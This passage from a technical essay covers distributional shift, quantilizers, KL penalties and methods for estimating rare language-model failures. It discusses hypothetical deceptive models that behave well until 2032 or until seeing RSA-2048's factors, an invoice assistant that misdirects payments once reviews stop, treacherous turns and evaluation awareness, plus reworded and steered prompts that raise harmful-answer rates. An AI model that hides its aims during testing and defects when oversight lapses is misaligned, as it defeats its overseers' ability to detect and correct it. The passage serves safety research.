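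Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the ratio by design. It ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 10,000, the same limit as best-of-100. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the expected harm is likewise at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

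The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains that, for any given cap on the ratio, no strategy achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The quantilizer has the same form as the worst case in robust training, with the score in place of the loss. If the highest-scoring actions are also the most harmful, the quantilizer produces the most harmful shift that the cap allows.

The guarantee on average harm also requires a limit on how good an action's hidden effects, the ones missing from the score, can be. Carey proves that without such a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose one human action in 1,000 causes a disaster worth −1 million and another causes a windfall worth +1 million, so the hidden effects cancel out on average. If the top 1% of actions by score contains all the disasters and none of the windfalls, a quantilizer that samples from that 1% causes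 a disaster 10% of the time, for an average loss of 100,000.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a misleading score. In all three, they did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximise the score. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in one control task, which had no theoretical guarantee. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, even though it had a guarantee. The theory assumes the exact base distribution is available, but the pinball quantilizers had to learn it from 380 recorded games.

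Selecting repeatedly can raise the probability of a rare event much more than selecting once. Suppose a one-in-a-million outcome requires three harmful steps in a row, each with probability one in 100. If a system generates 100 complete sequences and picks the one with the highest score, the outcome's probability is at most one in 10,000. If it instead generates 100 options at every step and the scorer always ranks a harmful option highest, each step has a 63% chance of going wrong and the outcome's probability is about 25%. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this compounding is one way that can happen.

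### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models have often tried to limit such effects with a KL penalty. They use reinforcement learning to make the model score higher, but penalise it for moving too far from a base policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The developers hope that actions a trusted policy would almost never take will remain rare.

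The KL divergence between the new policy and the base policy limits how much a shift can raise the probability of a rare event. Best-of-100 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from single answers, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most one in 10,000. A policy optimized only to produce that outcome can raise its probability to 31% with the same KL divergence. A divergence of b nats is enough to make an event certain if the base policy gives it a probability of e^(−b), which is one in 22,026 for 10 nats and about one in 485 million for 20 nats.

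In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) still consider KL a better constraint than total variation distance. If an action is impossible under the base policy, any finite KL penalty keeps it impossible. A limit on total variation allows it, and they prove that the only actions such a limit makes more likely are those optimal for the flawed reward. Their main objection to KL constraints is that the base policy is usually a learned imitation of the trusted policy rather than the trusted policy itself.

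Suppose an accountant never pays an invoice twice, while a model trained to imitate the accountant does so 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the accountant to the imitator is 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the accountant. Because KL has no triangle inequality, the two small divergences do not guarantee that the new policy's divergence from the accountant is small.

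Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations make this problem unavoidable for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers many possible models of the person it imitates. For every model that fits the past data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then starts maximising the reward. Both models fit the data equally well, so the second keeps its initial weight relative to the first. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, that relative weight is at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A reinforcement learner can then follow the second model for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. More data from the same person helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

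The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist within the budget, but training might not find it. To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher was less consistently silent. A language model judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

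The silence was condescending at worst, and the theorem concerns an idealised learner that nobody can build. But the experiment supports the claim that a model can switch its behaviour with a small increase in KL divergence and then continue the new behaviour with little further increase. Ten nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, so the average would make the change look negligible.

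The alternative they recommend comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Where the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to query the demonstrator for an action. If the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose a given action itself. Including the actions the demonstrator chooses when queried, no action is more than 1 + θ times as probable as it would be under the demonstrator alone, where θ is the probability of a query at that step. θ tends to shrink as the imitator learns.

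Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events which are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, even over a long sequence of actions, but the numerical guarantee is extremely weak. One example has a single step with two possible actions, an imitator that gives the true model half its initial weight, and a threshold of α = 0.01 for taking a model seriously. In that case, the formula limits the imitator's probability of causing an event to below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause it less than about once in 10²¹⁴ tries. In their toy simulation of a travel agency, the imitator did much better than the guarantee suggests. It asked for help in about 1.5% of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

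A KL penalty relative to this cautious imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator, so it solves the problem of a bad imitation. If the KL budget is large, an action the demonstrator takes one time in a million can still become common. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at scale. Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling are also vulnerable to a bad imitation when their base distribution is learned, because they multiply the imitator's probability of a harmful action, which may be much higher than the human's.

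### Shifts that the system causes

So far we have assumed that developers could, at least in principle, measure Q before release. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study cases where a system's own behaviour changes its later inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

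The same thing could happen to the invoice assistant if it overpaid Icelandic suppliers and they told others. If the share of krónur invoices doubled every month, it would rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand in ten months, even without an office in Reykjavik. If the assistant underpaid the suppliers instead, they would probably leave, and the error would become rarer.

The training method, as well as the objective, can affect whether a system learns to exploit such effects. Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict later. Ordinary training almost never found this strategy. Population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best, often found it when the population was large. In a second task, Q-learning, a standard method,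 also settled on the unwanted strategy in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

They then simulated a news service in which recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and readers' interests more. By the end, usually only one type of reader remained. If ten types had been equally common at the start, that type would have become ten times as common, and so would any failure that affected only those readers. Because the feedback was built into the simulation, the results are evidence about how training methods respond to it, not about how strong it is on real news sites.

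As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit later from changing the copy it was in. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most versions of the two simple tasks but did not work well for the news service. Where rotation does not work well, developers cannot rely on a K measured before release. They have to keep comparing new inputs with the old ones while the system runs, and repeat the comparison after each update.

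## Failures whose trigger cannot occur in training

The density-ratio bound does not cover the new currency, because the currency has zero probability under P. Many events that people call impossible in training have a nonzero probability but are too rare for anyone to observe. A tester has more options against these events than against one with zero probability under P.

### Mathematical zero and practical zero

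A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string the model could write. A probability is exactly zero only if developers set it to zero, for example by sampling only from the 50 most probable tokens, or if the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero.

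Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes harmful answers rare but does not normally make them impossible. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that alignment training may leave a small, nonzero probability of failure.

A tester can also give every input a nonzero probability by choosing each token uniformly at random. The support then includes every possible 100-token invoice, even those in currencies that do not exist yet. But with a vocabulary the size of Wu and Hilton's, each has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁶⁸, and the tester will never draw a legible invoice in practice.

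Even events with much larger probabilities are almost certain never to occur in training. Computers making a billion runs a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ runs by now. Their chance of encountering an event with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ per run even once would be about one in 23 trillion. The probability of such an event is practically zero, meaning that the expected number of occurrences across all the runs anyone will make is far below one.

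How small a probability must be to count as zero in practice depends on the number of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. But Wu and Hilton measured probabilities in that range by running small models on 4.3 billion random inputs, which would take far too much compute for a large model. A deployed service that answers a billion queries a day would have a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day on average.

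### What the data leave open

Suppose that two assistants, A and B, behave identically on every invoice that P can produce, but only A reads the new currency correctly. If L is the loss and w(x) is any weight the developers choose to give to an invoice x, then

Σ w(x) · P(x) · L_A(x) = Σ w(x) · P(x) · L_B(x)

The two sums are equal because, for every invoice, either the losses are the same or P(x) is zero. Data from P therefore cannot favour A over B, however many invoices the developers collect or how they weight them. If the new currency had a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under P, unlimited data would eventually favour A, but nobody could collect enough for that to happen.

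A tester who can only sample therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of zero. The difference matters to someone who can search P or calculate with it. A good enough search or calculation could in principle find the trigger if P gives it any probability, but if P gives it none, the developers first have to replace P with a distribution that contains the trigger.

Without such a distribution, any confidence in the assistant depends on an assumption about how training generalises. Perhaps A reads the three-letter currency code on the invoice and looks up the exchange rate, while B has learned a separate rule for each of fifty currencies. An engineer who expects training to produce A is assuming that training tends to produce one general rule rather than fifty special ones. This assumption may well be true, but its truth does not depend on the invoices from P.

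The developers can gather indirect evidence for the assumption. They could train the assistant fifty times, leaving out a different currency each time, and test each version on the omitted currency. If all fifty pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of unseen currencies that cause errors. This is evidence about the training method, and it applies to the new currency only if that currency resembles the fifty old ones.

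*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the general requirement as ensuring that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that developers can be confident about situations they cannot check. Reading the currency code is a right reason in this sense, but behaving well because it is being tested is a wrong one. Leaving out currencies would not expose this wrong reason, because the assistant would pass all fifty tests.

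### Waiting for 2032

Hilton describes a deceptive model with a conditional failure of this kind. The model works out the current year from clues such as the dates on newspaper articles. It does exactly what its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Every run before 2032 is clean, so no weighting of those runs can distinguish this model from a harmless one.

The model changes its behaviour when it concludes that the year is 2032, not whenever it sees the string "2032", which already appears in novels and forecasts. To trigger the change, a tester has to convince the model that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old articles might not work, because an intelligent system could notice that the news does not fit the date and conclude that it is being tested.

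Hilton suggests randomising whatever the tester cannot know. The tester does not know who will be president in 2032, so a program picks a name at random, and does the same for other details. Most of the resulting articles will be absurd, but one may be convincing. Suppose 20 details all have to look right and each random choice has a one in 100 chance of doing so. Each article then has a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, of being convincing. The Alignment Research Center uses the same multiplication for a catastrophe that requires 20 independent features inside a model to be active at once.

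The tester has raised the probability of a convincing article from exactly zero to a tiny positive number. Sampling still will not produce one, but methods that estimate a probability without finding an example could now apply. Wu and Hilton describe the aim as an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be very strict, so that a harmless model could not cause one by accident on some input in such a wide distribution.

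Randomising the details works only if the tester has guessed what the trigger is about. A member of Hilton's audience doubted that people could do this in general, since nobody would have predicted that humans would like ice cream. Hilton acknowledged that testers have to come up with plausible situations, as they do in adversarial training, where developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those inputs.

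The model might also misjudge the date, which would make the failure easier for testers to find. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a deceptive system that is extremely good at recognising training will probably make a mistake at some point. Its failure rate in training would then be tiny but still higher than that of a harmless system, which has no reason to take a catastrophic action and is very unlikely to take one by accident.

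### A puzzle nobody can solve

Such mistakes are almost impossible in an example by Paul Christiano. He imagines a model that behaves badly when it sees the solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody is known to have found the primes. The model can recognise the solution by multiplying the two numbers, even though neither it nor anyone else can produce them.

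Even an adversary that understands this model perfectly cannot find an input that makes it fail, so adversarial training does not work on it, although the flaw is easy to describe. Once somebody publishes the primes, anyone can trigger the failure by pasting them into a prompt.

Random noise could produce one of the two primes, with a probability of two in 10³⁰⁹ for a random number below 10³⁰⁹. The table compares this probability with those of the other triggers.

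| Trigger | Probability in the company's archive | Probability in a wider test distribution | Expected number in a billion test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice in krónur | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000, if testers add krónur invoices | 1,000,000 |
| Invoice in an unfamiliar currency | 0 | 1 in 1,000, if testers invent currencies | 1,000,000 |
| Convincing article from 2032 | 0 | 10⁻⁴⁰, with random details | 10⁻³¹ |
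| A prime factor of RSA-2048 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, with random numbers | 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

Three of these triggers have probability zero in the archive, but they differ in how hard they are to produce. A tester can easily invent a currency but could not find the primes in a lifetime. That difficulty matters more to the tester than whether P contains the trigger.

To get around this problem, Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. The description can be short and exact, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives his two conditions for such descriptions. It must still be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and if there is one on which the model would behave unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find it easily. The first condition excludes descriptions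 that already contain the bad behaviour, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass.

In a forum discussion of the example, one participant objected that a description may match nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. If it doesn't exist, the model is harmless and the adversary has raised a false alarm. That false alarm seems to do little harm, because an honest invoice assistant has no use for such a rule. A more serious objection from the same discussion is that a model could contain the rule in a heavily disguised form, and telling whether two circuits do the same thing in general takes a lot of computation.

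### Kosoy and Hubinger

Hubinger raised the RSA-2048 problem in his discussion with Kosoy under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator. Hubinger liked that the imitator compares many models of the demonstrator, but doubted that ordinary deep learning, which produces a single model, could offer anything similar.

Kosoy's proposal to train in synthetic environments came with a scoring rule. A program would sample the environments from a prior over possible environments, and in each one the predictor can either forecast what happens next or ask the user. Asking earns nothing, and a forecast earns

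1 − (1 − δ) · max over i of (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, and δ and ε are small constants. If δ is 0.1 and ε is negligible, a perfect forecast earns 0.1. Asking becomes the better choice once the forecast overstates the probability of any outcome by more than about 11%. A predictor that gives a probability of 1% to a one-in-a-million outcome scores −8,999. Kosoy thought this particular formula was probably not quite right, but it shows the intention, which is to reward forecasts only when the predictor has good grounds for confidence.

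Hubinger replied that training a model on this reward does not guarantee that the model pursues it. Kosoy answered that developers could compare the model's score with the best possible score and run the model in many more synthetic environments. Hubinger accepted this answer for random failures but not for conditional ones, and expected it to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to keep a model that can operate in the real world from working out whether it is in training.

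Kosoy asked how the model would tell deployment from training, since in both it finds itself in a random universe drawn from the same prior. Hubinger pointed to text from the internet, which would reveal the year, whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, how strong the controls on the model are and whether other models have begun to defect. Kosoy replied that her proposal used purely synthetic data, so the model would have no contact with the real world during training.

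Hubinger then doubted that such a model could compete with others. He argued that successful architectures suit the kinds of data common in our world, and that later training on real data would outweigh any good habits from the synthetic environments. Kosoy thought that developers could build the necessary regularities into the prior. She also argued that a system that makes a false prediction on purpose must contain the knowledge that it is false, so a similar system could use that knowledge to ask the user instead.

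Hubinger answered with a comparison of two agents that plan in the same way but have different goals. K stands for the length of the shortest description of something, M for an agent and U for its goal:

K(M_aligned) − K(M_deceptive) ≈ K(U_aligned) − K(U_deceptive)

A deceptive agent behaves well in training whatever its goal is, so its goal can be very simple, whereas an aligned agent must have the whole intended goal. If the intended goal takes 100 more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the chance that training produces an agent, training is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce the deceptive agent as the aligned one.

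Kosoy agreed that this explained why agents go wrong under distributional shift, but said her proposal involved no shift. The proposal assumes realizability, by which she meant that developers can treat the real environment as a sample from the training prior. Hubinger had understood the term to mean only that the truth has nonzero prior probability, and he did not see how that would help. He agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability as she defined it, but seriously questioned whether the assumption would hold in practice.

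### How much realizability has to provide

The two meanings of realizability correspond to the two kinds of zero. Suppose the real environment has prior probability w, and the model's failure probability, averaged over the whole prior, is f. The real environment contributes at least its own share to that average, so

failure probability in the real environment ≤ f/w

This is the density-ratio limit again, with K = 1/w. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, keeping the failure probability in the real environment to 1% would require f to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³, and showing that by testing would take roughly 4 × 10³² clean synthetic environments. The guarantee holds for any w above zero but is useless when w is practically zero. A commenter on the post estimates that an exact model of the human demonstrator has a prior probability of less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. The corresponding K would have more than 30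 trillion digits.

Kosoy's stronger assumption, that the real environment is a random draw from the prior, avoids this problem because the environment's expected failure probability is then f. In the invoice example, a program might generate economies, each with its own currencies, suppliers and billing customs. If the assistant makes no errors in 300 of them, the rule of three limits the share of such economies that cause errors to 1%. If the real economy is one more draw, that limit covers the new currency, the Reykjavik office and triggers that nobody has thought of. But the program might never generate an economy that replaces 100 old units of its currency with one new unit, as Iceland did in 1981. The limit would not apply to a real economy that did this, because it would be outside the program's support.

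Kosoy has shown that a conditional failure depends on a difference between testing and use that the system can respond to. If testing and use come from the same prior, the trigger is equally likely in both, and repeated testing limits the risk as it does for random failures. Hubinger has shown that a nonzero prior probability is not enough, and that a model with internet access can respond to many such differences. Neither has shown whether purely synthetic training can produce a useful system.

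Later evidence favours Hubinger's view for ordinary language models. *whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated* describes frontier models as highly evaluation-aware, meaning that they often recognise when they are being tested. It relays a suggestion that this is partly because one developer trained its models in environments closely related to the tests. However, a model can recognise a test without planning to behave differently once it ends. The observation also does not test Kosoy's proposal, because these models learned from real text. Even synthetic training might leave a difference between training and deployment that a model could use, since a model needs no knowledge of the real world to change its behaviour when its inputs become more complex than any it has met before.

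Another comment under the post sketches how an ideal learner could avoid a conditional failure without meeting the trigger in training. The learner predicts a series of zeros and ones, and keeps every hypothesis that has been right so far, weighted by its prior probability. The true hypothesis has weight at least δ, and all malign hypotheses together have weight at most ε (δ and ε here differ from the constants in Kosoy's formula). If the hypotheses that predict one value outweigh those that predict the other by more than ε, malign hypotheses cannot have decided the result, so the learner predicts that value. If the margin is smaller and both sides still have some weight, the learner asks the user.

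While the total weight is well above ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The total number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε at one in 1,000 and δ at one in a million, this comes to about 1,010 questions. If the predictions of one hypothesis change only in 2032, that hypothesis can't determine the overall prediction on its own when the year arrives. But according to one reply, there is a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would allow about 10³⁰ questions. The method also needs a learner that runs many hypotheses at once, and it assumes that the true hypothesis is among them.

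### Whether waiting for an opportunity is a shift

Suppose an accountant reviews every payment during the test and the company later stops the reviews. An assistant that starts sending money to the wrong account as soon as it learns the reviews have stopped has waited for an opportunity. Ending the reviews is a support change if the description of a run includes whether anyone reviews the payment, but if the description covers only the invoice, P and Q are the same.

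Abram Demski, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), calls any such change at deployment a "treacherous turn" if the system then competently pursues unwanted goals, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. David Krueger, the lead author of the study of auto-induced shift, has described a case that happens before deployment. A system learns to appear aligned during training and covertly pursues its own objective. As it becomes more capable, it finds a workable plan and carries it out before the developers have decided to release anything.

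The other participant in that discussion had argued that a system that defects only in deployment does so because its situation has changed so that it can now break out of its box. Krueger answered that in his case only the system's intelligence needs to change at first. Its inputs shift once it starts to act, but it causes that shift itself. He called the version with no earlier outside influence the classic vision of a treacherous turn, but considered it a bit more far-fetched.

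Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, extended the word "shift" to cover this. He pointed out that training and deployment usually differ in several ways at once. Developers update the model only in training, where mistakes do little harm and a sandbox often separates the model from the world. The inputs may also differ. These differences don't always occur together. WebGPT, a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, already had access to the real web in training. If training happens more and more in the real world, Jenner argued, the inputs may hardly change at release. The most important shift would then be a "cognitive distributional shift", in which a smarter system considers plans it had not considered before, and most of this shift might happen during training.

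Under the definition based on P and Q, neither Krueger's case nor Jenner's involves a shift until the system acts, because until then only the system has changed, not its inputs. Someone who counts the system's abilities as part of its situation will call the same events a shift. Up to this point the disagreement is only about wording, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour at the same time.

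A reference entry on LessWrong makes a similar point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The method does not assume that the data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so strictly speaking there is no distribution to shift away from. But a malign program can still copy a benign one's predictions until a wrong answer would be catastrophic.

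A simplified version shows why the method's guarantees do not prevent this. Suppose every program makes definite predictions and the learner follows the weighted majority. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the learner can therefore make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. But this limit does not determine when the mistakes happen, and a single one in use could be a disaster even if a thousand during training might do no harm. Removing the i.i.d. assumption therefore removes shift in the strict sense, but not the danger of a disastrous mistake after training.

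Other disagreements do lead to different predictions. If the danger comes from changes in the inputs, a model should turn bad when its surroundings change, even after training stops. If it comes from growing ability, a model should turn bad during further training, even when its surroundings stay the same. Developers could test this by varying one factor and holding the other fixed, at least with models too weak to do serious harm. The result affects where they should put their checks, because a careful release comes too late if the model turns bad during training, as in Krueger's case.

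Researchers also disagree about remedies. Jenner accepted that one could technically define deception as a type of shift, but expected its solutions to differ a lot from those for large shifts. A commenter mostly agreed, but argued that some general methods could handle both, such as an algorithm that asks a human whenever its models disagree. In the invoice example, training on more currencies should help an assistant that misreads unfamiliar ones, but there is no obvious reason why it would help with one that waits for the reviews to stop.

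It also matters whether the system is already waiting for its trigger at release. *More variations on pseudo-alignment* describes a model that is not deceptive in training but becomes so in deployment because of an input it meets there. The input could occur naturally or come from an adversary, such as a competing AI. Inspecting a model that waits for 2032 might reveal the rule before release. The same inspection might find no plan in a model that becomes deceptive only later, so developers would have to inspect it again while it is in use.

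## Estimating failure probabilities too small to observe

A tester can try to estimate a failure's probability without waiting for the failure to happen by chance, as long as that probability is nonzero under the test distribution. Estimating the probability of the krónur error to within about 10% by direct sampling takes around 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs. Researchers try to avoid so many runs in three ways. They make the failure common and correct the estimate for that change, they calculate the probability from the model's internal activity, or they extrapolate from the inputs that came closest to failing.

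### Making the failure common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal, a distribution in which the failure is common, instead of from P. It weights each failure by the probability of its input under P divided by the probability of that input under the proposal.

Suppose the developers suspect that unusual currencies cause trouble. They generate 1,000 test invoices, each with a 10% chance of being in krónur, and the assistant gets about 100 of them wrong. A krónur invoice is 100,000 times as common in this test as under P, so each wrong payment counts as only 0.00001 of a failure:

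estimated failure probability = 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This is the true value, one in a million. The number of krónur invoices varies from one test to the next, which gives the estimate a typical error of about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 111 million runs to be as accurate.

The best proposal would contain only invoices that fail, in the same relative proportions as under P. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But computing those weights requires already knowing that probability, so testers use a proposal that approximates the best one.

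A proposal that covers only some of the failures can give a misleading estimate. Suppose the assistant also misreads handwritten invoices, which make up one in 100,000 under P, so the true failure probability is 11 in a million. If only one in a million invoices drawn from the proposal is handwritten, a test of 1,000 invoices has a 99.9% chance of containing none. The estimate then stays at about one in a million, 11 times too low. In the other 0.1% of tests, one handwritten invoice counts as ten failures, and the estimate jumps to about 1%.

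As with reweighted test results, the estimate is still unbiased (correct on average), but a typical test gives an answer that is far too low, and nothing in the test reveals the error. The tester has to find each important kind of failure at least once, so importance sampling cannot help with a trigger that nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

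Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model. To alter it, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, and averaged them over each set. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model wrote, which made harmful answers much more likely.

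Each answer's weight is the probability that the original model would generate it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. This weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. Over 500 tokens, a ratio of 0.99 per token gives a weight of about 0.007, while a ratio of 1.01 gives about 145. With weights this uneven, a few answers can dominate the estimate.

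The researchers reduce the problem by letting the altered model write only the first few tokens. The original model finishes the answer, so the ratio for every later token is exactly 1. They also blend the two models' probabilities so the proposal can produce any answer the original model could give. They choose the strength of the steering, the switching point and the blend by comparing many settings on 10% of the queries, then use the best setting for all the queries.

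Most of the method's estimates from 1,000 samples per query agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. It also worked on harmless questions that tend to elicit flattery or invented facts, and it saved the most samples where the unwanted answers were rarest.

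These checks provide little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, because the researchers left out queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer. Yet some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Such an estimate could be much too low if steering produces one style of harmful answer while the original model's rare harmful answers are usually in another, as with the handwritten invoices. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

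### The same question in other words

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much a query's risk depends on its wording. They asked another language model, Grok-3, to rewrite each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. The table gives their estimates for one query, which asks for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

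| Model | Probability of a harmful answer, original wording | Same, riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1,100,000 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 7,700,000 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the table probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. But when the researchers sampled directly from the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers appeared about as often as the estimates predicted, so most of the increase seems to be real.

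If users were equally likely to choose any of the 25 rewordings, Phi-4's average risk on this question would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the risk of the original wording. A very precise estimate for the original would not have told a developer how often people would get a harmful answer. That rate depends mostly on how common the riskiest wordings are, so the developer needs a distribution over wordings.

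### Splitting a rare event into steps

Some newer methods, which need no proposal distribution, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. A tester can estimate each step's probability with a modest number of runs and multiply the results.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a technique from physical simulations. Suppose a model starts 100 answers to a harmful query, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the tester pauses and finds that 98 look like refusals and two look like they are complying. The tester continues with 50 of the refusals and 50 copies of the compliant openings. To keep each group's total weight unchanged, each refusal gets a weight of 0.98/50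 = 0.0196 and each compliant copy a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The original model continues all 100, and copies of the same opening can end differently. If five of the compliant copies become harmful answers and none of the refusals do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the unfinished answers, though a poor grouping makes it less accurate. They use the model's internal activations to judge which openings are promising. Because the original model writes every answer, a tester can reuse the same samples after changing the definition of harm. Importance sampling can make such reuse harder, because a proposal designed for one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

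Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar idea to prompts. Their method treats the model as a black box, using only its answers. They studied answers that waste computing power by running on for thousands of tokens, and answers that repeat themselves endlessly.

The procedure starts with 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into a prompt of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. In one experiment, the researchers sent 1,000 such prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens. They made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, keeping only changes that still led to answers of at least 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the answers now had at least 1,022 tokens. After another round, the cutoff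 was 2,243 tokens. In the final set, 23.3% of the answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

Both methods depend on signs that a failure is getting closer. Length is such a sign, since an answer of 2,000 tokens is partway to 6,000. But a correct payment in Danish kroner is no closer to the krónur error than a correct payment in dollars. If payments can only be scored 0 for correct and 1 for wrong, every payment in the first sample would probably score 0, and the tester would have no basis for choosing which invoices to continue with.

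### Probabilities that belong to a distribution

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the surrogate that Eshra and colleagues use to build their prompts. When NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B supplied the vocabulary for its own prompts, 54.5% of them led it to write at least 20,000 tokens. With prompts from a small Qwen model, the estimate for Nemotron was 0.93%, about 59 times lower. Only the distribution of prompts differed between the two estimates.

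A model has a failure rate only relative to a distribution of inputs, so neither figure is its true rate. Multiplying either figure by the number of prompts the model will receive in use would also be a mistake, because the prompts in the experiment are strings of tokens chosen by a formula. Eshra and colleagues present their estimates as controlled comparisons, not as forecasts of what users will see.

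A shared prompt distribution makes it possible to compare models. On prompts from the same Qwen surrogate, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. When two of these models also received prompts from a second surrogate, their estimates changed by factors of up to 56, but their ranking did not change for either kind of failure.

At their highest tested reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens with a probability of 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a probability of 0.03%. Part of this difference comes from the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts before Claude could produce a long answer.

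The researchers checked four of their estimates against direct sampling, running their method five times for each. In all four cases, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

### Calculating from internal activations

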